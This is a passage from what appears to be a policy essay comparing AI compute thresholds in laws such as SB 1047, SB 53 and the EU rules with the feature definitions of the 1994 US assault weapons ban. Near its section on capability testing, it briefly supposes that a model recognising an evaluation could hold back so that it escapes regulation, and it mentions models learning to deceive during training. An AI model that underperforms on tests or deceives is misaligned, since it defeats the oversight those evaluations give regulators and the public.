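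Governor Gavin Newsom of California raised the problem of under-inclusion in September 2024, when he vetoed SB 1047, an earlier bill on large AI models. Rosenthal-Larrea and Finn report that he said in his veto message that smaller, specialized models could be as risky as the large models the bill covered, or riskier. He also thought the focus on large models could hold back useful innovation. A year later he signed SB 53, which has the same weakness, so his objection evidently did not rule out a compute threshold in a law that mostly requires companies to publish and report.

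Falling computing costs would also soon have let developers exceed SB 1047's compute threshold and remain exempt, even without any attempt to avoid the law. The bill covered a model only if it exceeded both a compute threshold and a cost threshold. *Boiler Wrecks, Tainted Meat, and Other Red Flags* (2026), a law review article, cites a projection that a training cost of about $155 million in 2024 would drop to $31 million by 2029. It adds that Anthropic trained Claude 3.7 with just under 10^26 operations for a few tens of millions of dollars. New York's RAISE Act also had a cost threshold, of $100 million, before its March 2026 amendment.

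*Compute Thresholds are Ineffective*, a newsletter essay from spring 2024, points out that developers have an incentive to use less compute even without regulation. The essay contrasts compute with the size thresholds in the Dodd-Frank Act, which puts stricter rules on larger US banks. Banks generally want to grow, so they would have to give up growth to stay under a size threshold. Compute is an expense that developers would cut anyway if they could get the same results, and a threshold gives them one more reason to. Gun makers, by contrast, had no pressing reason to remove flash suppressors before 1994.

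Efficiency gains are probably the best argument for expecting models to fall below the threshold. But developers can use them to train either an equally good model for less money or a better one for the same money, and the leading companies have often chosen the better model. No known model had passed 10^26 operations when the essay appeared, and several have since.

Critics also object to what the thresholds deliberately leave out. Tech Policy Press' *Bigger Might Not Be Better* points to systems that need relatively little computation and already affect decisions in policing, welfare and hiring, often harming poor people and minorities. Opponents of the gun ban similarly cited figures showing that assault weapons accounted for about 2 percent of violent crimes. The complaint has some force as a criticism of legislators' priorities but less as a criticism of the definition, because the frontier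 laws target catastrophes, which a hiring algorithm is unlikely to cause.

Some defenders of compute thresholds accept much of this. Anthropic called SB 53's threshold "an acceptable starting point" when it endorsed the bill, and warned that some powerful models might fall outside it. LawAI, a legal research institute, told a California working group that any threshold will become obsolete but that a law still needs one. It considers compute better than the alternatives for now because compute correlates with risk and officials can measure and verify it. It asks legislators to make the number easy to change.

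### Were the banned features cosmetic?

The argument starts from the claim, made most strongly by gun-rights advocates, that the features test counted parts that did not matter. According to the Congressional Research Service, these advocates argued that the listed features were "largely cosmetic" and that the banned guns were no more lethal than other common semiautomatics. A column on the conservative site Townhall (2019) called the whole category "arbitrary, mutable and illogical" because politicians decide what goes into it. The Regulatory Review's *Defining “Assault Weapons”* (2018) gives the example of a Remington shotgun that John Kerry used for trap shooting in 2004. A later bill would have banned it because a small protrusion on its stock improves the user's grip.

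The word "cosmetic" also fits that example poorly, because a protrusion that improves the grip has a function. The Heritage Foundation (2019), a conservative think tank that opposes such bans, testified to Congress that pistol grips and forward grips let people shoot more steadily and accurately. It argued that accuracy matters more to hunters and people defending themselves than to a mass shooter, who may not care which victim a bullet hits. This is a reasonable argument against banning grips, but it contradicts the claim that they are cosmetic.

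Gun-control advocates disagree about which features matter, though less than one might expect. In a study for the Violence Policy Center, which supports a ban, Diaz (2003) argued that assault weapons look the way they do because of how they are designed to work. He identified a large magazine, a rear pistol grip, and a forward grip or barrel shroud as the parts that let a person spray bullets over a wide area, even from the hip. But he thought most of the other listed features, including bayonet mounts, grenade launchers, threaded barrels and flash suppressors, had nothing to do with why the guns were so deadly, and that this was why makers had evaded the ban so easily.

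A leading advocate of banning these guns agreed with the gun lobby about bayonet mounts and threaded barrels. Koper and colleagues judged the list as a whole more harshly, and also said it was unknown whether removing every military-style feature would bring any measurable benefit beyond that of limiting magazine capacity.

The two best-known redesigns fit Diaz's account fairly well. Colt removed only parts that Diaz considered irrelevant and kept the pistol grip. Intratec removed the barrel shroud, which Diaz considered important. But the AB-10 kept its magazine in front of the grip, and Diaz noted that the magazine often serves as a forward handhold on pistols of this type.

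So the first premise is right about much of the rifle list, overstated for grips and shrouds, and wrong about magazines, which Congress restricted separately. The larger fault was that Congress gave a pistol grip and a bayonet mount equal weight and allowed one feature, so a maker could drop the useless parts and keep the useful one. Giffords, a gun-control group, draws the same lesson in *Assault Weapons*, its guide to state and federal law. It blames the loophole on the two-feature test and on "some purely cosmetic features", and recommends banning a gun with any one feature.

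The Washington State Legislature's *House Bill 1240* (2023) follows that approach. As introduced, it would ban any semiautomatic centerfire rifle that takes a detachable magazine and has at least one listed feature. Its drafters left bayonet mounts off the list, added forward grips, barrel shrouds and muzzle brakes, which reduce recoil, and included a finding that the features of assault weapons are not "merely cosmetic". Under one clause, a pistol grip still counts if the maker joins it to the stock with a fin, presumably because makers had tried this under similar laws elsewhere. If so, makers kept looking for ways around the definition even when it covered parts that mattered, although doing so made the rifle more awkward to hold.

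The dispute reached the Supreme Court on 2 December 2026, when the justices took up the bans in Connecticut and the Chicago area. Whitehurst (2026), in *Supreme Court weighs assault weapons bans in a major Second Amendment showdown*, reports that gun-rights advocates consider a ban on the country's most popular rifles unconstitutional. That argument would be just as strong if every listed feature made the rifles deadlier.

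To get under a compute threshold, a developer has to reduce the total number of operations, because there is no list of features from which to drop the useless ones. How much this reduces the danger depends on how much those operations contribute to what the model can do.

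## The argument that compute is a cause of danger, not an outward feature

Defenders of compute thresholds think the computing operations used to train a model contribute a great deal to the danger it poses. On this view, compute is a proxy for the danger but also one of its causes.

Heim and Koessler (2024) make this case in *Training Compute Thresholds*. They argue that a developer can't use less compute and keep the same capability if the design and training method stay the same. A developer could more easily adjust a model's score on a particular test, which makes test scores a poor legal threshold. They accept that better methods reduce the compute needed for a given capability each year, but they class this as natural progress rather than circumvention. That distinction may not reassure regulators, since a model that falls below the threshold because of a better method is just as exempt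 as one its developer deliberately kept below it.

### Scaling laws

The claim that compute drives capability depends on scaling laws. These are formulas that researchers have fitted to the results of many training runs, and they relate a model's loss to its size, its training data and its compute. Loss is a measure of error, which for a language model means how badly it predicts the next token. A common form is:

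loss ≈ floor + A × (training compute)^(−α)

The floor is the error that no amount of training removes. Researchers find A and α by experiment. If α were 0.1, each tenfold increase in compute would remove about a fifth of the remaining error above the floor. Error would keep falling, but each further reduction of the same size would take more compute.

Developers can use these curves for planning. OpenAI fitted one to small models and predicted GPT-4's final loss very accurately, according to *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, a 2025 law journal article from LawAI by Pistillo, Van Arsdale and colleagues. Heim also co-wrote the article, so its broad agreement with the earlier paper is unsurprising.

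### Compute as a first filter

Compute also has practical advantages for a regulator. Developers know a training run's total compute in advance, so they can tighten security before there is a model to steal. Outsiders can check the total without learning how the model works. Pistillo and colleagues point out that cloud companies already bill by the chip-hour, and a regulator could convert those bills into a maximum number of operations. The check is weaker when a company trains on its own chips, because no outside firm holds the records.

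A compute threshold also spares small developers without a separate exemption. Heim and Koessler estimate that the computing for a final training run costs about $7 million at 10^25 operations and $70 million at 10^26, assuming cheap chip rental. Few universities or start-ups can pay that, although the threshold spares fewer of them as chips get cheaper.

Heim and Koessler call compute "a very crude proxy for risk" and argue that the cruder a proxy is, the lighter and more provisional the duties attached to it should be. They think a developer that crosses a compute threshold should have to notify the government, test its model and assess the risks. The test results should then determine which safeguards the developer needs, and it should be free to drop early precautions that prove unnecessary. They compare this with the US Environmental Protection Agency, which begins an ecological risk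 assessment by checking whether contaminants exceed a set concentration and studies the risk closely only if they do.

The 1994 act had no closer second look. The state AI laws have one, but they leave most of it to the developer.

More guarded support came from the experts whom Governor Newsom asked for advice after he vetoed SB 1047. Bommasani, Singer and colleagues (2025), in *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, agree that developers can estimate compute early and that outsiders may be able to verify it. But they conclude that compute thresholds "should not be used alone" and that, if legislators use them at all, they probably work best as a cheap first screen. Their objections are fairly serious:

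- Text, image and audio models need very different amounts of compute.
- Better methods would force legislators to update the number very often.
- Compute takes no account of how widely people use a model.
- Developers are moving effort from training to inference compute.
- Distillation and training text written by other models make the total hard to add up.

California enacted SB 53 three months later, with no measure of capability or use in its definition of a frontier model.

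### Fittings and working parts

Three questions help to tell a cosmetic feature from one that causes harm:

1. Does the danger fall if the maker removes the feature?
2. What does removing it cost the maker?
3. Can officials see the feature before harm occurs?

Only the question about danger tests whether a feature is a cause. How hard the feature is to remove indicates how much avoidance to expect, and how visible it is determines whether regulators can apply a law in time.

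| Feature | Does the danger fall without it? | What does the maker lose? | Can officials see it before harm? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bayonet mount | Hardly at all | Almost nothing | Yes, by looking at the gun |
| Flash suppressor | Very little; the gun fires the same cartridges as fast | Little | Yes, by looking at the gun |
| Magazine capacity above 10 rounds | Yes; the shooter has to reload sooner | A feature that many buyers want | Yes, by counting rounds |
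| Training compute above the threshold | Usually, but a small cut makes little difference | Some of the model's capability | Yes, from the developer's plans and records |

Officials can see all four in advance, but the four differ in how much danger they cause and how much a maker loses by giving them up. Colt, for example, gave up the bayonet mount and flash suppressor and kept selling its rifle.

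A compute threshold therefore most resembles the 1994 act's magazine limit, not its features test. Congress capped the number of rounds a magazine could hold, and the danger rises with that number. Manufacturers couldn't comply by removing something their customers never used. The exact number is somewhat arbitrary for both magazines and compute. A limit on a working part can still take a long time to have any effect, as the magazine limit did because tens of millions of older magazines stayed legal.

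Compute differs from magazine capacity in two ways. Regulators can count the rounds that fit in a magazine, but they have to rely on records to learn how many operations went into training a model, because the finished model doesn't show it. Magazine capacity also works the same way whoever made the magazine, while a developer with good methods can get a much better model from 10^26 operations than one with poor methods. If methods differ a lot or change quickly, compute becomes a worse guide to a model's capability.

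### How well compute predicts capability

Models trained with more compute tend to score higher on benchmarks. *Accuracy increases with estimated training compute* (Denain, 2025) found this pattern but had to leave out many of the best models, including OpenAI's o1, because nobody outside the companies had compute estimates for them. Epoch AI also finds that general capability correlates strongly with both training compute and release date. Newer models usually have both more compute and better methods, so these correlations can't show by themselves how much of the improvement came from compute.

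Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, tried to separate the two. They first placed 179 models and 38 benchmarks on a single scale, on which a model scores 50 percent when its capability equals the benchmark's difficulty. GPT-4 came out at 1.60 and GPT-5 at 2.65. They then compared models within each of three Llama families from Meta. Because Meta trained the members of a family in the same way on the same data, the differences between them should mostly reflect compute. The fitted relationship was:

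capability = k × ln(training compute) + b

Here b is the quality of the method, and k averaged 0.168. Multiplying compute by ten therefore adds 0.168 × 2.30, or about 0.39, a bit over a third of the distance from GPT-4 to GPT-5. Halving compute subtracts about 0.12.

The leading models were improving by about 0.55 a year, so a developer that halved its compute would fall about two and a half months behind. Ho and colleagues also convert their scale into the length of task a model can complete, measured by how long the task would take a person. By that measure, halving compute reduces the length of task a model can complete by about a third.

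This partly supports the defenders. A developer that cut its compute to a tenth would lose about eight months of progress, which few companies would accept to avoid filing reports. But one that planned a run of 1.1×10^26 operations and stopped at 0.99×10^26 would lose less than two weeks, and the law would not cover the resulting model even though it was almost exactly as capable as the one planned. Any numerical threshold has this problem, including the 1994 ban's ten-round magazine limit, and it matters most when many products are close to the threshold.

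The estimates are also rough, since k ranged from 0.12 to 0.20 across the three families, which had only four models each. Epoch AI's capabilities index, which uses a rescaled version of the same method, shows how the gains can shrink. Its scores for the Llama 3.1 models with 8, 70 and 405 billion parameters are about 115, 125 and 129. Going from 70 to 405 billion took nearly six times the compute and raised the score by about 3.5 points, while the best models have gained 14 points a year since September 2024.

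GPT-4.5, which OpenAI released in February 2025, fits the older pattern. According to tmychow's blog post *Pre-training isn't dead, it's just resting*, the model used ten times as much pre-training compute as GPT-4 and performed at least as well as the trend in Meta's Llama 3 models would suggest. It scored 2.09 on Ho and colleagues' scale, 0.49 above GPT-4, and compute alone would account for 0.39 of that difference.

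GPT-5 does not fit the pattern. It came out six months after GPT-4.5 and scored 0.56 higher. By the formula, a gain of that size would take about 28 times as much compute if the methods had not changed. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) estimates that OpenAI very likely used less compute to train GPT-5 than GPT-4.5.

The main reason is post-training, the further training a model gets after pre-training has taught it to predict text. Until 2024 most developers spent about a hundred times as much compute on pre-training as on post-training. Around September 2024 they found ways to train models to reason through a problem before answering, and extra post-training began to improve performance much more. In Epoch AI's rough illustration, a developer that might have spent $200 million on pre-training and $2 million on post-training could now cut pre-training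 to $20 million and get the same overall performance. OpenAI then focused on post-training a smaller model, partly because of competitive pressure and because post-training a model as large as GPT-4.5 would have taken too long.

CSIS counted three models above 10^26 operations, including GPT-4.5 but not GPT-5. If the compute estimates are right, a law with that threshold would have covered GPT-4.5 but missed GPT-5, the stronger model. OpenAI would still have been a frontier developer because of GPT-4.5, but the duty to publish a transparency report applies to each frontier model, so it could have released GPT-5 without one.

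There are other exceptions. Josh You, an analyst at Epoch AI, told the AI news site Transformer that he believes OpenAI judged GPT-4.5 worse at coding than Anthropic's smaller Claude 3.6 Sonnet, although GPT-4.5 scores higher on Epoch AI's overall index. Epoch AI also mentions Meta's Llama 4 Behemoth, which used more than three times GPT-4's compute but didn't clearly beat the best competing models. Most leading models in the two and a half years after GPT-4 used less than three times its compute.

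Epoch AI expected the exception to be temporary. Developers were increasing post-training compute about tenfold every four months. At that rate, post-training compute that started at a hundredth of pre-training compute would match it in about eight months, and further increases would then add heavily to the total. So Epoch AI predicted that GPT-6 would probably need more compute than GPT-4.5. If that reasoning is right, developers found a new way to improve models with relatively little compute, and they will use more once those easy gains run out. Total compute would then become a better guide again, at least until the next change of method.

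The episode also weakens the case for Heim and Koessler's recommendation that laws count only pre-training compute, which they made partly because fine-tuning usually added only about 1 percent. The state laws also count fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, which now looks like the better choice. They still leave out inference compute, though, and Epoch AI notes that inference compute, reinforcement learning and reasoning all grew in the same few months that capability progress sped up, which makes it hard to say how much each contributed.

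### From capability to risk

Benchmark scores are themselves a proxy. Heim and Koessler describe three imperfect correlations: compute with loss, loss with capability, and capability with risk. If each correlation were 0.8 and compute were related to risk only through these steps, the correlation between compute and risk would be only about 0.5.

The link from capability to risk is probably the weakest, and the benchmark studies don't test it. Ho and colleagues warn that their benchmarks lean toward mathematics and reasoning, so a high score is not direct evidence that a model could help someone make a weapon.

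Particular skills can also appear more abruptly than average scores suggest. Pistillo and colleagues cite arithmetic in OpenAI's GPT-3 models, where smaller versions scored close to zero and performance jumped once training compute reached about 2×10^22 operations. Critics have argued that such jumps come from scoring answers as right or wrong, and that a finer measure would show steady improvement. Pistillo and colleagues reply that right or wrong is often what matters. That seems correct for dangerous tasks, since a nearly correct recipe for a pathogen may not work.

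A calculation in *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth* (2025) suggests how steady progress could produce a sudden change. If a model must get every step of a task right, its chance of finishing is its per-step success rate raised to the power of the number of steps. Raising that rate from 80 to 90 percent increases the chance of finishing a ten-step task from about 11 percent to about 35 percent. The calculation ignores the ability of many current systems to notice and fix their mistakes, but it shows why a modest improvement might matter a great deal to someone attempting a long and difficult project.

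Risk also depends on things outside the model. Heim and Koessler list how many people are willing and able to misuse AI, whether AI helps attackers more than defenders, and how well institutions cope with emergencies. Two models with the same capability can therefore pose different risks if one is released when society is better prepared. More capable models may be safer in some respects, because they make fewer errors and can be harder to trick. Heim and Koessler say there isn't enough evidence to tell whether these benefits outweigh the greater harm that results when people rely on such models and the models fail.

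Some dangerous models need very little compute. MegaSyn, a tool for designing drug molecules, normally screens out toxic compounds. When researchers reversed it to look for the most toxic ones, it produced tens of thousands of candidates in under six hours. The candidates included known chemical warfare agents and new compounds that the researchers predicted would be at least as deadly. DeepMind's AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, also took far less compute than the leading language models, and some researchers worry that it could be misused. Pistillo and colleagues concede that in some fields the compute needed may be so low that a threshold is no practical restriction. Defenders of compute thresholds have to rely on other laws to regulate those models.

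## The argument for defining by function, capability or company

Defenders of compute thresholds concede that other laws must cover dangerous models that take little computing power to train. Some writers go further and would drop proxies for danger altogether. They want the law to define regulated products by what they can do, or by which companies make them. If a maker avoided the law by removing a dangerous function, its product would be safer, which is the law's purpose. A company also can't reduce its size as easily as Colt removed a bayonet mount. Lawmakers have already tried some of these definitions on guns, with mixed results.

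### What a legal definition needs

Schuett's *Defining the scope of AI regulations* (2019) sets out six requirements for a legal definition. Most come from constitutional principles in the EU and the US, such as the American rule that a law is void if people have to guess at its meaning. The others are good drafting practice. Schuett rated four ways of defining what an AI law covers. In the table, "yes" means the definition meets the requirement.

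| Requirement | The term "AI" | Technical approach, such as reinforcement learning | Application, such as facial recognition | Capability, such as handling physical objects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Not over-inclusive | No | No | Yes | No |
| Not under-inclusive | No | No | No | No |
| Precise: it is clear which cases fall under it | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Understandable to people without expert knowledge | Debatable | Yes | Yes | Yes |
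| Practicable: officials can apply it with little effort and the information they usually have | Debatable | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Flexible enough to survive technical progress | Yes | Unknown | Debatable | Yes |

No single element meets every criterion, so Schuett recommended combining them. His example is a law on facial recognition systems that police use and that were built by supervised learning (training on labeled examples).

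Compute has no column, but by these requirements a compute threshold is precise and fairly practicable, and its weak point is flexibility. The 1994 features test had much the same strengths and weakness. Capability looks better because it is both precise and flexible, but Schuett's examples were abilities that a system either has or lacks, such as moving objects with a robotic hand or making a decision without a human. The frontier laws address expert-level help in making a weapon, which is a matter of degree.

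Schuett doubted that anyone could define human-level general intelligence precisely enough for a statute. He suggested instead naming abilities that might lead to it, such as an agent's ability to improve its own performance repeatedly. It is unclear whether that would cover a model that helps engineers train its successor, because the model is improving a different model's performance.

### A gun defined by what it does

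The federal definition of a machine gun is based on function and is sixty years older than the assault weapons ban. It covers any weapon that automatically fires more than one shot, without reloading by hand, "by a single function of the trigger", a phrase the president of the National Rifle Association proposed to Congress in 1934. It also covers parts designed to convert an ordinary gun into a machine gun.

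The wording held up well for decades. ATF applied it to devices that a list of features written in 1934 would have missed, including a motorized fishing reel that one owner fitted inside a rifle's trigger guard to work the trigger, and a glove with a piston that did the same.

The definition failed on the bump stock, which the Supreme Court considered in *Garland v. Cargill* (2024). A bump stock replaces a rifle's ordinary stock and lets the rest of the gun slide back and forth. The shooter keeps the trigger finger still on a ledge and pushes the gun forward with the other hand, which presses the trigger against the finger and fires the gun. The recoil then drives the gun back, releasing the trigger, and the forward push fires it again. An ordinary person can fire an AR-15 about 60 times a minute and a professional up to 180. With a bump stock the rate is 400 to 800, close to the M-16's 700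 to 950.

ATF told people more than ten times that rifles with bump stocks were not machine guns. After a gunman in Las Vegas used such rifles to kill 58 people and wound more than 500 in October 2017, ATF reversed its position and ordered owners to destroy or surrender their bump stocks. Michael Cargill surrendered two of his and sued.

The Supreme Court ruled for him by six votes to three. The majority reasoned that the trigger still has to reset between shots, so each shot is a separate function of the trigger, and that the firing isn't automatic either because the shooter has to keep pushing the gun forward. The three dissenting justices thought "function" meant what the shooter does. A shooter using a bump stock starts the firing once and keeps up the pressure, much as an M-16 user holds the trigger down. The dissenters also complained that the ruling would let manufacturers get around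 the law, and noted that one seller already advertised its bump stocks as the closest a buyer could legally get to automatic fire.

The majority answered that complaint by holding that a law isn't useless just because it covers less than its purpose might suggest, and that Congress could have based the definition on rate of fire but hadn't. Justice Alito agreed, though he had little doubt that the Congress of 1934 would have seen no real difference between a machine gun and a rifle with a bump stock. His remedy was for Congress to amend the law, but bills to ban bump stocks had been stalling there since 2017. If an AI law sets its threshold at 10^26 operations, a court that reads statutes this way won't treat a model trained with 0.99×10^26 as covered just because it is nearly as capable as one above the threshold.

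Congress had defined machine guns by a mechanical function, and bump stocks reach the same rate of fire through a different mechanism. A limit on the rate of fire would have addressed the danger more directly but been harder to apply. People can bump-fire an unmodified semiautomatic rifle with a belt loop or a rubber band, though less accurately, so a strict limit might have covered every AR-15. The rate also depends on how fast the shooter pulls the trigger, so officials would have had to decide whose speed to measure.

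### Covering equivalents

Legislators who expect avoidance can add an equivalence clause, which extends a definition to things that do the same job. Congress considered one in 1994, for "substantial substitutes" of the named guns, and dropped it. Thirty years later, California's legislators considered and dropped a similar clause in SB 1047, the AI bill that Governor Newsom vetoed.

The version the state senate passed in May 2024 covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations, as well as any model trained with enough compute that one could reasonably expect it to match, on common benchmarks, such a model trained in 2024. According to Bullock and colleagues' LawAI paper, *Legal Considerations for Defining "Frontier Model"* (2024), the second test was meant to keep the bill from going out of date as developers learned to build strong models with less compute. That test would almost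 certainly have covered GPT-5, which Epoch AI thinks OpenAI trained with less compute than the weaker GPT-4.5.

After critics argued that the bill would stifle innovation, the state assembly removed the equivalence clause and added a minimum training cost of $100 million. The clause would have covered more models as methods improved, while the cost minimum would have exempted more models as computing got cheaper.

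One problem with the clause was that a developer would have had to compare its model with one that nobody had released, because no model on the market in 2024 had passed 10^26 operations. Another was that the comparison stayed fixed at 2024, so ever cheaper models would have met it, perhaps including some that a university could afford.

Courts can also strike down an equivalence clause for vagueness. In 1989 the city of Columbus, Ohio, banned 46 guns by maker and model, along with other models by the same maker that had the same action and only "slight modifications or enhancements". In *Springfield Armory, Inc. v. City of Columbus* (1994), the Sixth Circuit, a federal appeals court, struck down the whole assault weapon ban. The judges could not tell which changes were slight, and asked whether a new version of a Colt rifle that fired twice as fast, or held four times as many rounds, would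 still be covered. A buyer also would not know whether one gun was a modification of another, since that depends on how the maker developed it.

The judges objected just as much to the list without the clause, because Columbus had banned Colt's AR-15 Sporter while seven other companies could still sell identical rifles. The judges suggested the city write a general definition instead, and one of their examples was the features test in the federal bill that became law a few weeks later.

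Massachusetts shows how far officials can stretch an equivalence clause without changing a word of it. State law there repeats the 1994 federal definition, including the ban on "copies or duplicates" of the named guns. Federal authorities had read that phrase to mean more or less exact copies. In July 2016 the Massachusetts Attorney General's Office's *Enforcement Notice* (2016) gave it a much wider meaning, with two tests:

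- **Similarity:** a gun is a copy if its internal working parts are substantially similar to those of a named gun.
- **Interchangeability:** a gun is a copy if its receiver, the part that houses the firing mechanism, takes two or more working parts that are the same as a named gun's or interchangeable with them. The trigger assembly, the bolt carrier and the magazine port all count.

Colt's Match Target took AR-15 magazines, so one more shared part, such as the trigger assembly, would have made it a copy. Removing the bayonet mount and flash suppressor would not have changed that, because a gun built as a copy remains one whatever the seller removes. The office also treats purely cosmetic resemblance as irrelevant. The change affected many guns. In *Enforcing the Massachusetts Assault Weapons Ban*, the office gives an estimate of 10,000 copycat weapons sold in the state in 2015.

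Six days after the notice, Bennett (2016) wrote to the attorney general from the state's public safety office that there was "a great deal of uncertainty" about which guns she meant. Gun dealers sued, arguing in *Pullman Complaint for Declaratory Relief* (2016) that the notice was unconstitutionally vague and that the legislature had specifically rejected this reading of the law before amending it in 1998.

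The interchangeability test is still more definite than "slight modifications", since a gunsmith can check whether a part fits. But it compares mechanisms, and guns with different mechanisms can do the same job. The office listed the Ruger Mini-14 as not a copy, although the judges in the Columbus case had described it as firing .223 cartridges from a detachable magazine "just like the Colt AR-15 Sporter".

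An equivalence clause might fare better in AI law. Judges apply the vagueness rule more strictly when a law carries criminal penalties, as the Columbus ordinance did, and the state AI laws rely mainly on civil ones. A few companies with lawyers and their own benchmark results would have to understand the clause, rather than ordinary gun buyers. These companies also know which of their models are derived from others. The final SB 1047 relied on that knowledge when it covered models fine-tuned from a covered model, if the fine-tuning took at least 3×10^25 operations and cost more than $10 million.

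The EU has an equivalence clause in force, which lets the European Commission designate models below the compute line if their capabilities or impact are equivalent to those of the upper tier. The Commission considers seven criteria, including the number of parameters, the training data, benchmark results and the number of users. The wording is as loose as anything in the Columbus ordinance, but the Commission has to make a decision about a particular model, so a developer doesn't have to guess whether it is covered. The drawback is that the Commission has to notice the model first.

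### Testing what a model can do

A capability definition regulates models according to whether they can do something dangerous. Bullock and colleagues warn that a definition built on several layers of proxies can easily drift from its purpose, and a capability definition has one layer fewer than a compute threshold. It would cover a dangerous model whether the developer had used 10^24 operations or 10^27, or had invented a method nobody foresaw.

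The main drawback of defining by capability is that developers generally can't measure capabilities until they have a trained model to test, whereas they know their compute in advance. Rules based on capability can therefore govern a model's release, but they can't easily require a company to secure its systems against theft while it trains the model. In *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) describe this as a serious gap, because some of the most worrying traits, such as a tendency to deceive, would probably arise during training.

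Capability also depends on things outside the product. Columbus rewrote its ordinance to ban any semiautomatic centerfire rifle that "accepts a detachable magazine with a capacity of 20 rounds or more". The Sixth Circuit struck down the new version in *Peoples Rights Organization, Inc. v. City of Columbus* (1998), although its opinion in the first case had cited a Cleveland ordinance with nearly the same wording as a good model. A rifle that takes a detachable magazine will take one of any size that somebody makes for it. One plaintiff owned a hunting rifle with a four-round magazine and had never seen a larger one, yet he would have been a criminal if a 20-round version existed anywhere. The ordinance was harsher still because it applied even to owners who didn't know their guns were illegal. Judge Merritt, who had written the 1994 opinion, dissented.

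Defining AI models by capability raises a similar problem. Ball and Ramakrishnan note that reasoning models do better on many tasks when they have more computing time to think, and that developers combine models with other software that extends their abilities. A model might fail a test of hacking skill with a minute to think and pass it with a day and better tools. A capability definition would have to say how much time and which tools testers should allow, and a developer that wanted to avoid regulation would prefer a short test. Nobody can list in advance all the tools that people will connect to a model, whereas most gun owners could easily find out which magazines exist.

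Unlike a rifle's bayonet mount, a model's behavior may also change when the model suspects a test. Recent models sometimes remark during an evaluation that they may be in one, though this doesn't show that they act on the suspicion. A model that recognizes a test could in principle hold back, and a legal definition that depends on the score would then fail to cover it.

Ball and Ramakrishnan's most practical objection is that if a bad test result brings a developer under the law, the developer has a reason not to run the test, or not to look very hard. The public currently relies on the companies for much of what it knows about dangerous capabilities, so such a law could leave everyone less informed. Counting the features on a rifle had no such effect, because Colt already knew which features its rifles had.

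Bullock and colleagues also discuss defining frontier models by how little anyone knows about them. US chemical law works this way. The Environmental Protection Agency keeps a list of chemicals that have been made in the country, and any chemical missing from the list counts as new and gets extra scrutiny. Under a similar AI law, a model would leave the frontier category once regulators understood it, so the definition would change with the technology. But officials would still need a way to decide which models are unfamiliar, and Bullock and colleagues expect this to require a proxy or a formal classification process.

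The federal government may already be exercising this kind of judgment without a published test. ARI (2026), a group that campaigns for AI regulation, wrote in August that the Trump administration was regularly preventing releases of frontier models on "unspecified criteria". Such a standard is flexible and leaves developers no line to design around, but it fails Schuett's precision requirement because developers can't know whether they may release a model until the government tells them.

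### Regulating the company

Ball and Ramakrishnan would avoid most of these problems by regulating developers instead of models. Their illustrative definition covers anyone who spent more than $1 billion on advanced, general-purpose AI research and development in the previous calendar year, or plans to in the current one. The law would then apply to the company's whole operation, whatever it was training.

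Part of their case is that small models have become very good. OpenAI's o1-mini outperformed many leading models at coding and mathematics when it came out in September 2024, and it almost certainly fell below SB 1047's threshold. A developer could also run hundreds of small models together, and they wouldn't obviously be safer than one large model just because each took less compute to train.

Other risks come from a company's conduct rather than from any one model. A company might let a foreign government steal a valuable training method, or fail to vet an employee who then sabotages its safety systems. A law that applies only to models above a threshold does little to address either. Regulating the company also spares regulators from deciding when a modified model becomes a new one, because the company could report on all its systems at regular intervals. Ball and Ramakrishnan compare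 this with finance, where US regulators supervise banks as institutions because their products change quickly. Drug regulators approve each product separately, but a drug doesn't change after it leaves the factory.

To avoid regulation, a developer could split its research on paper among several firms so that none of them spent $1 billion. Ball and Ramakrishnan answer that courts and regulators have long dealt with this trick, for example by treating companies under common control as one, and that it would be easy to spot among the handful of firms at the frontier. Developers could also use creative bookkeeping to lower their reported spending. *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* (2025) proposes seven principles for accounting standards, partly to reduce that sort of gaming.

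Legislators have already adopted part of the idea, though they have kept the compute threshold as the way in. California's SB 53 puts its heavier duties on frontier developers whose gross revenue, together with that of their affiliates, exceeded $500 million in the previous year. The July version of the FRONTIER Act adds spending. According to Rep. Lori Trahan's office, it would count affiliates' money as well and look back over 36 months:

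| Tier in the FRONTIER Act | Gross revenue | Spending on AI development |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | No minimum | No minimum |
| Large frontier developer | Above $50 million | At least $1 billion |
| Very large frontier developer | Above $5 billion | At least $10 billion |

Both conditions have to hold, which produces some odd results. Suppose a start-up has trained a model with 2×10^26 operations, spent $3 billion of its investors' money and earned $40 million in revenue. Under both the federal bill and the California law, it would be an ordinary frontier developer with no duty to publish a safety framework, even if its model were the best in the world. With $60 million in revenue, it would become a large developer under the federal bill but not in California.

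Companies are unlikely to stay below a revenue threshold on purpose, because they would have to turn away customers. The threshold is more likely to miss a well-funded laboratory that hasn't started selling anything yet. That exemption may be deliberate, to protect start-ups, but a company's revenue has little to do with what its models can do.

The California Report, which experts wrote for Governor Newsom, raised a broader form of this objection a few weeks before Ball and Ramakrishnan published. It advised against relying on general measures of a developer's size, such as headcount, because a small company can build a very capable model and a large company in another industry may train only modest models for its own use. A test based on AI spending partly meets the objection, since it ignores a car maker's factories and payroll, but it would still miss a dangerous model that somebody found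 a cheap way to build.

Ball and Ramakrishnan accept that if dangerous abilities spread to models well behind the frontier, a rule for the biggest spenders will miss many of the people who can cause harm, and they admit that they have no very good answer. They suggest investing heavily in making critical infrastructure more resilient, and say that strict controls on possessing powerful models would threaten personal liberty and might not work. A company rule, like a compute threshold, works best when only a few firms can build the most dangerous systems.

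### Regulating uses

The remaining option is to regulate what people do with AI, as Colorado did in a 2024 law on systems that help make important decisions about people, such as whether to hire them. Developers cannot easily avoid such a rule by redesigning a model, because the rule depends on how the model is used. But Ball and Ramakrishnan argue that these laws can cover far too much. They examined a similar 2025 Texas bill, which defined "decision" so broadly that a small business advertising a job on social media might have had to write an impact assessment, because an algorithm chooses who sees the advertisement. Use-based rules also come too late for some of the catastrophes that the frontier laws address, since a user is unlikely to detect that a model learned during training to deceive people. The two kinds of law can coexist. The FRONTIER Act would let states regulate how people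 use AI but bar them from adding their own rules on catastrophic risk.

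## What studies of the ban found about redesigned guns and gun violence

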